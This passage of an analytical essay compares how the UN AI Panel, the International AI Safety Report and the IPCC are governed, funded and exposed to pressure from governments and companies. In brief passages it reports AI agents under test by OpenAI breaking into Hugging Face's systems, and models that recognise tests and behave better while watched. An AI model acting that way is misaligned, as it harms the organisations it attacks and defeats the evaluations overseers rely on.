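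The resolution gives the Panel no budget of its own. It asks the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources" and encourages voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. The July report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. It says the Panel could not have done its work without them.

The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat. Governments had not wanted it in that role, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. UN agencies with an interest in AI compete for donors and influence, so governments preferred to draw on a working group that includes many of them. The secretariat does have staff from several agencies, including the ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office. The three people who helped with drafting and editing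 come from the United Nations University. They report to the Panel on content and to the university on administrative matters, so the Office does not direct their writing.

The resolution gives the members little guidance on how to reach conclusions, and it has no rules for settling disagreements, reviewing drafts or correcting errors. The Panel has to write its own rules, whereas governments wrote the IPCC's. The UK asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

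### How the International AI Safety Report works

The Safety Report has simpler rules that put the chair in charge. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the procedures for the first edition. Under these, the chair appoints the writers and has "final decision-making authority" over the report's scope and wording. As host of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK commissioned Bengio as chair.

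Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country at the summit could nominate one member, and so could the UN. The advisers comment on drafts, and the chair tries to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides, which nobody at the IPCC has the power to do. Advisers who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The second edition appeared in February 2026. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), its independent writing team of more than 30 people "jointly had full discretion" over the content. Saudi Arabia and China, two of the most active objectors at the IPCC, both nominated advisers, but neither country could block any of the text.

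The secretariat has nine staff from the UK government's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Under the 2024 rules, it advises the chair on whom to appoint as writers, coordinates edits after the advisers have commented, and helps make the report suitable for policymakers. The UK has agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they find a permanent international home for it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

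The UK government also said there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 edition, while praising the "valuable input" of industry leaders who had reviewed it. Both statements can be true only if influence means the power to insist on a change. Eighteen companies and other industry organisations reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments, but the 2024 rules do not require the secretariat to do so, so readers may be unable to find out what the companies asked for.

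### Where governments can still apply pressure

Both AI assessments are better protected than the IPCC against some kinds of pressure and more exposed to others.

| Point of pressure | IPCC | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of chair | Governments elect the chair by secret ballot | Members elect two co-chairs | The UK commissioned the chair |
| Choice of authors | Scientists on the Bureau select them, mostly from government and observer nominations | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | Chair appoints them |
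| Reputation of the authors | Hundreds of authors, with confidential declarations of interests | 40 members, with declarations required but not published | More than 30 writers under one chair |
| Wording | Governments approve the summary line by line | Governments have no approval role | Government nominees advise and the chair decides |
| Timetable | Governments decide by consensus | The resolution requires a report every year | Editions appear before international AI summits |
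| Money and staff | Voluntary fund, with a budget that needs consensus | Voluntary donations and UN staff | Staff from the UK government and Mila |
| Survival | No end date | The General Assembly can review its mandate in 2027–28 | Depends on continued UK support or a new host |

The General Assembly could review the Panel's mandate before the members' terms end in February 2029. Under the resolution, it may decide at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, whether to continue the arrangement. A report that angers many governments could therefore lead the Assembly to end the Panel, but a single government could not do so alone, because the Assembly can decide by vote.

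The Safety Report has no such protection. If the UK lost interest, it could withdraw its staff, much as NASA ended the contract behind the US climate assessment. The writers work at universities and institutes in many countries and could continue without the UK, but someone else would need to organise the work and the consultation with governments.

Bengio leads both assessments, and two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The Panel's first report also cites the Safety Report as evidence. This overlap helps the two avoid duplicating work but makes each a weaker check on the other. An attack on Bengio's reputation, like the one on Ben Santer's in 1996, could also damage both.

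### The dispute over a link to governments

Before the Panel existed, governments disagreed about how much say they should have in it. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. According to Oweke, the bloc wanted a limited link for governments to guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating experts. Global North countries "fervently opposed" any channel that governments might use to influence the Panel.

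In the 1980s, by contrast, the United States was among those who wanted governments to have a role in the IPCC. Oweke took part in the AI negotiations for one side, so his account may favour that side, but the resolution looks like a compromise between the two positions. It calls for geographical balance and attention to government nominations, but gives governments no body like the IPCC's Plenary.

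Both sides agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, but they could not agree on detailed principles for how it should work. Oweke says they settled for a vague resolution because it was politically convenient. This left the members free to write their own rules, but without an agreed procedure to cite when critics questioned their independence.

### The vote of February 2026

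The General Assembly appointed the 40 members on 12 February 2026. It would normally have done so without a vote, but the United States asked for one and voted against the list. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay also opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not record a vote.

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "nontransparent way". The last complaint had some basis, because although the resolution required an open call with published criteria, it did not require the Secretary-General to explain why he chose one candidate over another. The Group of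 77 (2026), the bloc of developing countries, had also argued for a transparent selection but welcomed the list of members.

The United States had allowed the founding resolution to pass without a vote less than six months earlier, so its opposition had hardened by February. It left some room for a change of mind by objecting to the Panel "as currently constituted", and Lovelace said Washington would support "like-minded nations" working together on AI. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced AI models but did not release it to the public. The administration therefore seems to accept that somebody should assess these models, but it prefers to control how.

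The vote also shows that the Panel benefits from not depending on consensus, a requirement that has stalled the IPCC's timetable. The United States, which has the world's largest AI industry, objected to the whole Panel, but the Panel's members started work three weeks later. The United States can still affect the Panel indirectly. The Panel's secretariat relies partly on existing UN resources, so cuts to the UN's general funding could reduce its staff.

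Ukraine objected to one nominee, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had put forward. Its delegate expressed "serious reservations" about him, citing his links to Russian institutions and to a state-owned bank. According to the UN press summary of the meeting, he was involved in "managing" the bank. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* describes his role more narrowly, as managing director for "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, and says he chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. These are still substantial ties to the Russian state, and Ukraine could reasonably question his independence from it. But the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not vote against him without voting against the rest. It abstained but supported an EU statement welcoming the Panel, and Neznamov took his seat.

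Other governments told the new members what to emphasise. China wanted them to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". Iran asked them to listen to developing countries. The Panel's first report discusses at length how unevenly AI skills, computing power and language coverage are spread, but this doesn't prove that government pressure was the reason. Many of the Panel's members come from developing countries and could have chosen the topic themselves.

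### The United States and the 2026 Safety Report

The United States also stopped backing the Safety Report. In November 2025, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) reported that the Expert Advisory Panel had representatives of 30 countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February 2026, names 29, and the United States is not among them.

Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to support the final version after commenting on earlier drafts. The 2025 edition had named the US Department of Commerce as a participant. The department did not respond when a journalist asked about the change, so the reasons are unclear. US officials may have disliked particular findings, or may have been avoiding international commitments. The second explanation fits the timing, because Trump had announced in January that the country would leave 66 international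 organisations.

The decision had little effect on the report itself. The chair does not need governments to agree, many of the writers still came from American institutions such as Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and MIT, and American companies reviewed the draft. The report mainly lost political support, since the government best placed to regulate those companies had not endorsed it. Government approval matters less when the report does not require it, but a government that has never approved a report can also ignore it more easily.

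### Disputes over interests and donors

The most detailed criticism of the Panel's independence came a week after its first report. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the report contained no declarations of members' interests. The report named the donors but did not say how much each had given, whether they had given money or other help, or whether they had set conditions. The critics, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, did not oppose the idea of a panel, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

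Some of the missing information should already exist, because the resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures or specify who should review them. The IPCC also keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

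Some of the members' ties are public. Oweke noted that four of the 40 have their main jobs at large US technology companies, and the Panel's website shows who they are:

- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft research lab in Kenya.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce.

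None of the 40 people lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. Company researchers know things about advanced AI that few academics can find out, which is a good reason to include them. But they may hold shares in their employers or need permission to speak freely, and readers cannot tell this from a job title.

Tucker and colleagues said they had found no "evidence of capture". They also said it was unclear whether governments might filter the Panel's findings, as they do with IPCC summaries. This concern seems overstated, because the resolution gives governments no power to approve a report. The Panel confirmed in a September press release that its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval".

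On 25 September the British news site Byline Times made a more serious accusation. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had invested in companies it had assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but that word alone does not show whether the UN accepted that a conflict had affected the Panel's work or only that members and donors had interests it needed to manage.

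If a donor has also financed a company that the Panel assesses, the public should know how much it gave and on what terms. The tie alone does not show that anyone changed a finding. Four days earlier, the Panel had published a brief criticising OpenAI's security and the way companies train AI agents, which a panel protecting OpenAI's investors would be unlikely to do. However, some critics think warnings about powerful AI help the companies, and an article in Tech Policy Press argued in July that warnings of existential risk work as "free advertising" for their products. On that view, even a critical report could serve a donor's interests, so nobody can tell from its tone whether the donor influenced it. Full declarations and donor agreements would be better evidence.

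Companies have other ways to reach the UN. On the day the Panel released its first report, Axios reported that the UN and the ITU were setting up a separate AI for Good Global Commission, according to Common Dreams. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, co-chairs it with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, and Amazon's chief executive is a member. The commission has no authority over the Panel, but it gives executives a prominent place to present their views to the same governments.

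### The Panel's first two publications

The Panel works fast. Its members first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The report was ready for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, to which the UN invited all 193 member states, according to Brookings (2026). The next report is due in time for the second Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

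The Panel worked so quickly that it had little time for outside review. The IPCC's first two rounds of comments normally take at least 16 weeks, almost as long as the Panel took to produce its entire report. The Panel described its text as a starting point for wider consultation with outside experts, which means much of the scrutiny will come after publication.

The report states its conclusions as a "broad consensus" and says no member should be expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues objected that this hides the members' disagreements, although documenting disagreement is part of the Panel's mandate. They also said the report relied heavily on evidence from AI developers, after warning that developers design most of the safety tests for their own products.

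*Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, said that the report's claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model rested on three sources with an interest in the subject. The reference list supports this. Two of the sources are Anthropic's own publications, and the third is a post by Mozilla, which had used the model to find security flaws in its Firefox browser. The blog post went too far in calling them a closed circle of marketing, because Mozilla had used the model itself. But Mozilla's post is not an independent test, and the report would have been more convincing with one.

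The report may also have been too favourable to a UN project. It says the Global Fund on AI that Guterres proposed "may help" countries pay for the data, computing power and skills they need. A critique in Tech Policy Press argued that such investment need not reduce dependence, since a country's own data centres could still run on NVIDIA chips and American cloud services. The Panel's endorsement was mild, but Guterres had chosen its members, and the report is supposed to avoid prescribing policy.

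The Panel's first thematic brief dealt with a single incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) announced the brief on 21 September, about two months after the attack. The Panel issued it unedited so that it would be available while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly.

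The Panel said in its brief that stopping this attack did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. It identified overlooked security practices as the immediate lesson and suggested that training methods might be a deeper cause. The Panel was therefore willing to criticise a powerful company in front of governments eager to attract AI investment. The IPCC, which avoids commenting even on individual new studies, would not have responded so quickly. But Oweke warned that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so the Panel runs a greater risk of publishing a mistake.

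### How AI differs from climate change

Outsiders could check the temperature record disputed after the 2009 email leak because the weather data were public. Few could run a similar check on an advanced AI model, because the company that builds it also holds the training data, the model itself and most of the test results. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025. The Panel's July report says that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures.

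A company can therefore weaken an assessment without lobbying anyone, by keeping an unfavourable result to itself. Oweke notes that some large technology companies face accusations of suppressing such research by their own employees. Even the tests a company shares may not be good evidence, because some models can recognise when they are being tested and may then behave better than they do in ordinary use. The Hugging Face attack also shows how outsiders depend on what companies disclose. Although more details came out in the following weeks, members of Congress were still demanding urgent action to understand what had happened.

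AI development is also much more concentrated than greenhouse gas emissions. In 2025 institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models and those in China 35, compared with 13 in the rest of the world. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China had 15 per cent. If a country stays away from the IPCC, scientists elsewhere can still measure the warming of the atmosphere, but a country that hosts most of the leading AI companies has more control over what assessors can find out.

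The US government has shown that it can use that control. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to compel Anthropic to disable two of its most advanced models worldwide. Tucker and colleagues say the suspension lasted 18 days. The directive's purpose was not to stop research, but the same power could cut foreign scientists off from a model they were studying.

This concentration changes which governments have a reason to object. Climate findings threaten the interests of oil exporters, coal users and fast-growing economies, which can form a large group in the Plenary. Most countries have no leading AI company to protect, and many want an independent source of information because they cannot test the models themselves. This helps explain why only two governments opposed the Panel's members. The concentration also means that opposition from one or two governments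 could affect the quality of the evidence more than it would in climate science.

Reports on AI also have to appear much more often than the IPCC's. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Five months later, the UN AI Panel put the number using conversational AI at more than a billion. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but a report on the IPCC's schedule would be badly out of date before it appeared. Bengio and colleagues found even a yearly report too slow, and published two short updates between the first and second editions of the Safety Report.

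Delay is a less useful tactic against an annual report. A government that holds up an IPCC volume can keep it out of a review that happens only every five years, whereas a missed AI report would leave a gap of about a year. But authors who publish every year have less time to check their work, and they have to rely on company documents and papers that no journal has reviewed. The IPCC's glacier error survived two rounds of review. The AI authors have fewer chances to catch mistakes before publication, and their opponents have a new report to search for errors every year.

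## Ways to protect an assessment, and what each costs

The UN AI Panel still has to write most of its procedures, and the General Assembly can reconsider its mandate from September 2027. Reformers therefore have a chance to add protections before a serious attack, whereas the IPCC wrote many of its rules only after the scandals of 2009 and 2010. Most of the proposed protections copy something an older body has tried, so there is some evidence of how they work. People disagree most about whether governments should approve the content of an AI assessment.

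### Choosing members and leaders

Governments could remove Robert Watson as IPCC chair in 2002 because they elected the chair. The UN AI Panel's members elect their own co-chairs, so a hostile government cannot organise a vote among governments to replace them. But governments may feel less bound to listen to leaders they did not choose.

The Panel is more exposed when its members' terms end. All 40 end on 11 February 2029, according to the UN record of the vote, and the founding resolution does not say whether members can serve again. A Secretary-General under pressure could replace everyone at once. If terms were staggered, 13 or 14 members would leave each year. One bad round of appointments would then change only about a third of the Panel, and the remaining members could teach the newcomers how it works.

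Staggering the appointments would mean a vote every year, and the United States could object each time. But smaller appointments might attract less attention. At the meeting that appointed the Panel, the Assembly also chose two members of the Joint Inspection Unit, a UN oversight body, without a vote, and one of the two was American.

Letting experts be nominated without their governments protects an assessment when a government withholds names, as the United States did for AR7 before the universities' Academic Alliance stepped in. Anyone could apply to the Panel during a five-week open call in autumn 2025, which drew candidates from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. This also helps experts whose governments are merely disorganised. Hughes, in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, reports that only half of the IPCC's contact offices in developing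 countries nominated anyone for the fourth assessment, compared with over 90 per cent in developed countries. Some scientists from developing countries got in through an international organisation or another country's government instead.

Industry can use the same route. Business lobby groups could speak during the IPCC's approval sessions until 1995. The IPCC restricted outside groups that year, after the Global Climate Coalition appeared to be helping Saudi Arabia and Kuwait slow down a meeting. An open call also gives more power to whoever makes the selection, and UN officials did not have to explain their choices.

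### Publishing interests, methods and disagreements

Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish every member's interests and set up a standing committee that can make members withdraw from discussions in which they have a conflict. Of the three existing systems they compare, they prefer the European Medicines Agency's, which puts individual declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a committee review them. The founding resolution requires disclosure but has no rule on withdrawal.

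Published declarations would have let readers check part of the Byline Times story about the Panel's donors, though they would not have prevented its accusations. Disclosure can also take little effort. Tech Policy Press ran the article by Tucker and colleagues with a one-line note saying that the publication had received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund also supports the Panel.

Withdrawal has a larger drawback, because it removes people from the discussions they know most about. For example, a Google DeepMind employee might have to leave when the Panel assesses Google's models. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) goes further. It proposes barring current employees of companies and governments, and consultants who earn significant sums from either, from the main expert committee. Each working group could still include up to three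 experts with ties to industry. This rule would have kept the four Panel members who work for large US technology companies off the main committee. It would also exclude government scientists, which could be a serious loss for countries that have few other experts.

Published working methods protect authors against the charge that they broke the rules. When the energy lobby attacked Ben Santer in 1996, the IPCC's rules neither allowed nor prohibited his late edits, so both sides could claim to be right. Tucker and colleagues, like the UK, want the Panel to publish its procedures, including how members weigh evidence, choose topics and decide when they have reached consensus. They ask, for instance, why the first report gave so much more attention to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risks than to harms from existing systems. This emphasis matches the research of some prominent members.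 Tucker and colleagues do not doubt those members' integrity, but without a published method nobody can tell whether the Panel chose its priorities based on the evidence.

*Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), a European Union regulation on the scientists who advise on the EU's AI law, lets them adopt such rules quickly, by simple majority. They must review the rules at least every two years. But they also need their secretariat's agreement, which gives officials a veto over the procedures.

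Tucker and colleagues also want summaries of meetings and records of deliberation, but members who expect these to be published may keep their doubts to themselves. The emails leaked in 2009 showed how effectively opponents can use scientists' informal remarks against them. The Panel could get most of the benefit by publishing its reasons for major decisions and its replies to reviewers, as the IPCC does with review comments.

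Recording dissent lets a member object without blocking the report. In 2024, Ireland's adviser to the Safety Report recorded a dissent that called the interim edition's tone "excessively negative" (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*). The report still came out. Opponents can quote a dissent to suggest that experts are evenly split, so an assessment should also state how many members share it.

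### Corrections and deadlines

The UN AI Panel has no set procedure for correcting errors, just as the IPCC had none when the glacier story broke. The panel acknowledged in its July report that "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision", but updating a report with new research is different from admitting a mistake.

The Panel could copy much of the IPCC's procedure, including the use of outside experts when authors deny an error. It would need shorter deadlines, because a disputed case at the IPCC can take eight months, by which time an annual panel has almost finished its next report. A faster procedure would take up more of the members' time, and opponents could overload the Panel with complaints, as they overloaded the Climatic Research Unit with information requests. The IPCC's narrow definition of an error would help limit the number of complaints.

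A fixed publication calendar prevents the kind of delay that has left AR7 without a timetable after six meetings. The UN General Assembly tied the Panel's annual report to the Global Dialogue, so governments do not have to agree on a new date each time. But the Dialogue is held alongside other UN meetings, and its date moves with them. The second Dialogue comes only ten months after the first, which shortens the time the authors have to write the next report. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel does not control this calendar.

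A fixed date also pressures authors to publish before the work is ready. The Panel could set a minimum period for outside review and hold back any chapter that has not completed it. The report would still come out on time, but it might leave out the most disputed subject.

### Money and staff

Tucker and colleagues propose a pooled fund instead of earmarked national donations, so that nobody can link one government's money to one finding. Pooling works best with many donors. The Panel's July report names only four, so at least one of them must have provided a quarter or more of the total. The United States has historically given about 30 per cent of the voluntary contributions to the IPCC. When a donor of that size leaves a fund, the others must pay about 43 per cent more to replace its share. Capping each donor at 10 per cent of the fund would limit that increase to at most about 11 per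 cent, but the Panel would need at least ten donors and might have to turn down money.

The UN's regular budget is the main alternative. It has funded the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) for nearly seven decades. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) find that this funding made the committee stable but limited its size. They also point out that IPBES, the biodiversity panel, constantly has to raise money for its trust fund. But the regular budget has become less secure. The Global Solutions Initiative notes that a shortage of money has led the UN to look for savings, including moving staff to cheaper cities.

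Neither arrangement helps if nobody has permission to spend. The IPCC already has a pooled fund but nearly had to stop work at the end of 2026 because its members must agree on the budget by consensus. A rule that continues the previous year's budget until members agree on a new one would remove that threat, but it would also make wasteful spending harder to cut.

The Panel's secretariat presents a different risk, because the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates it, also promotes its own policies. According to the United Nations, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work but can give "substantive support" when the Panel asks. Tucker and colleagues want a clear barrier between the two. The IPCC's experience suggests that support staff can influence a report without giving orders. Its technical support units have mostly worked at the developed-country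 co-chair's institution, and Hughes finds that, as a result, those co-chairs' scientific outlook and research networks came to dominate the reports.

A separate secretariat might know less about AI. Pouget and colleagues attribute much of the first Safety Report's success to the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), and they doubt that the UN could match it. Velasco and colleagues favour keeping scientific assessment separate from regulation and praise the choice of an independent panel for AI. But Velasco heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the Panel's secretariat, so this is an insider's judgement.

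### Whether governments should approve the text

Oweke describes two ways an assessment can fail. People stop trusting the science if governments are too involved, and governments may ignore it if they are shut out. The main proposals for AI differ on which danger is worse.

Morse and colleagues want governments to approve the report, but without the IPCC's consensus rule. They expect governments that approve a report to publicise and use it, and they think an annual report needs a faster rule than the IPCC's. Under their plan, the UN General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states for three-year terms. The UN's nuclear and civil aviation agencies have similar councils, of 35 and 36 states. A committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would write the report, and their text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. Any council member could add a dissenting footnote.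 The council would approve the final report by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds vote if not.

The plan would stop a few governments from deleting an accurate finding. In Berlin in 2014, the objectors could remove the figures on country groups because the text could not be approved without their agreement. In a council of 40 with a two-thirds rule, they would have needed 27 votes. But a majority that large could also overrule the experts, whereas at the IPCC authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. The bloc of developing countries that Oweke represented has 134 of the UN's 193 members, or 69 per cent. If seats on the council matched UN membership, the bloc would hold about 28, enough to rewrite a report on its own. Its members often disagree, as some did in Berlin, and regional quotas could change the numbers, but a two-thirds rule offers little protection against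 an interest that most governments share.

It also only partly protects an assessment from being ignored. At any time, 153 UN members would have no seat, and a government that had lost a vote on the text would have less reason to accept it.

Pouget and colleagues think no single report can be fast, rigorous and broad and also have governments' support, so they propose two. The UN would produce one every few years on a wide range of risks and benefits, with governments involved throughout, as at the IPCC. Independent academics would write the other at least once a year, on the risks of advanced AI only. Governments might endorse its list of questions but would have no control over its answers. A formal agreement would let the UN use the independent report without either report having to wait for the other. Robert Trager worked on this proposal and the one for a council, so the two proposals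 are less opposed than they look.

Under this arrangement, a government that blocked the UN report could not also block the independent one, but it could treat the UN report as the only official one and dismiss newer findings until the next edition. Two reports would also need two sets of staff and would compete for the same experts. Pouget and colleagues admit that copying the IPCC may be too ambitious, since the IPCC's own politics have become more difficult.

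Pouget and colleagues also found no ideal host for the independent report. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has the most experience producing annual technical reports, but China is unlikely to join as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, is more independent and inclusive but often raises money project by project. The network of national AI safety institutes has technical knowledge but few member countries. In 2024 they rated the network strong at withstanding political disputes, but the United States has since declined to back the 2026 Safety Report.

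Governments have since created a different arrangement, in which the UN AI Panel and the Safety Report each publish about once a year without needing governments' approval. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN panel might pay too little attention to the risks of advanced AI and still fail to win governments' support. The first concern looks wrong so far, since Tucker and colleagues complain of too much attention to those risks, and it is too early to judge the second.

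Others would keep governments out of assessments altogether. Wealthy countries took this position on the Panel's reports during the UN negotiations. Before the Panel was formed, Bommasani (2025) argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that scientists should establish their consensus through NeurIPS, an AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He considers the international AI summits too political. At the 2023 summit, US vice president Kamala Harris said that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", while at the 2025 summit her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

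A conference would be hard for governments to control but easier for companies to influence. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, and thinks it can manage this in much the same way as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, whereas the industry's money supports the whole conference.

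Bommasani also expects policymakers to be convinced by a consensus that convinces AI scientists. The record is mixed. The US Department of Energy's rejection of the 1985 Villach report counts against this view, but the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change commissioned by the UK alone, influenced the UN's work without any formal link. UNSCEAR's reports have shaped radiation safety standards even though governments only review the drafts. Pouget and colleagues think this works because radiation science changes slowly and the committee avoids economic questions, neither of which is true of AI.

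Involving governments seems to help, since Hughes finds that they build knowledge by reviewing drafts. But even their approval guarantees little, as the dispute over whether to "welcome" the IPCC's 1.5°C report showed.

| Assessment | Who settles the text | What one objecting government can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC summaries | Governments by consensus, with authors checking accuracy | Block a sentence | Accurate findings can disappear |
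| IPBES summaries | Governments, usually in less detail than at the IPCC | Object during approval | Still open to political bargaining |
| UNSCEAR | Its scientific committee | Comment on drafts | Only 31 countries have seats |
| Council proposed by Morse and colleagues | Experts, unless two-thirds of the council amends the text | Add a footnote | A large majority can overrule the experts |
| UN AI Panel | Its 40 members | Comment | Governments have little stake in the result |
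| International AI Safety Report | The chair | Have a dissent noted | Much depends on one person |

### What the vote of 117 to 2 shows about voting rules

In February 2026, governments voted 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to appoint the Panel's members. Under a consensus rule, either of the two opponents could have blocked the appointments.

If the list had needed two-thirds of the votes cast, the threshold would have been 80 of 119, because the General Assembly does not count abstentions. The list received 117 votes, or 98 per cent. If all 117 supporters had held, the United States and Paraguay would have needed another 57 governments to vote with them to defeat it.

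The list would have failed if the rule had required two-thirds of all members. The threshold would have been 129 of 193, and the list received 117 votes, or 61 per cent. Only two governments opposed it, but 72 recorded no vote. Under such a rule, not voting has the same effect as voting no, so a government could help stop a report without being seen to object. A two-thirds rule that replaces consensus therefore has to specify whether it counts all members or only those voting.

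A majority can appoint experts and publish a report, but it cannot make the losing side cooperate. The United States lost the vote heavily, and allies including Canada, Israel and South Korea joined a statement welcoming the Panel. Neither the vote nor the statement gave the Panel access to anything inside an American AI company. The US government can tell its agencies not to help, and it can use export controls to cut off access to a model, as it did in June 2026.

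Morse and colleagues recognise part of the problem and want a norm that the leading AI countries always have seats on the council, because leaving them out would "significantly undermine" its credibility. But a norm cannot make a government stand for election. A seat would also give the United States only one vote in 40 and the right to add a footnote, which is a weak reason to share information. A veto would be a stronger reason to take part, but it would let the United States block the findings.

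Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect confidential data from the companies and remove sensitive details before passing it on to scientists. Reporting requirements could oblige companies to take part, and "safe harbour" rules could protect those that share information honestly. However, for most of the leading companies, the strongest requirements would have to come from the US government.

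Companies can still cooperate voluntarily, as some did by reviewing the 2026 Safety Report, but then they decide what to share. An assessment body could publish what data it requested and which companies refused to provide it. This wouldn't require a government vote, but some companies might prefer the bad publicity to disclosing the data.
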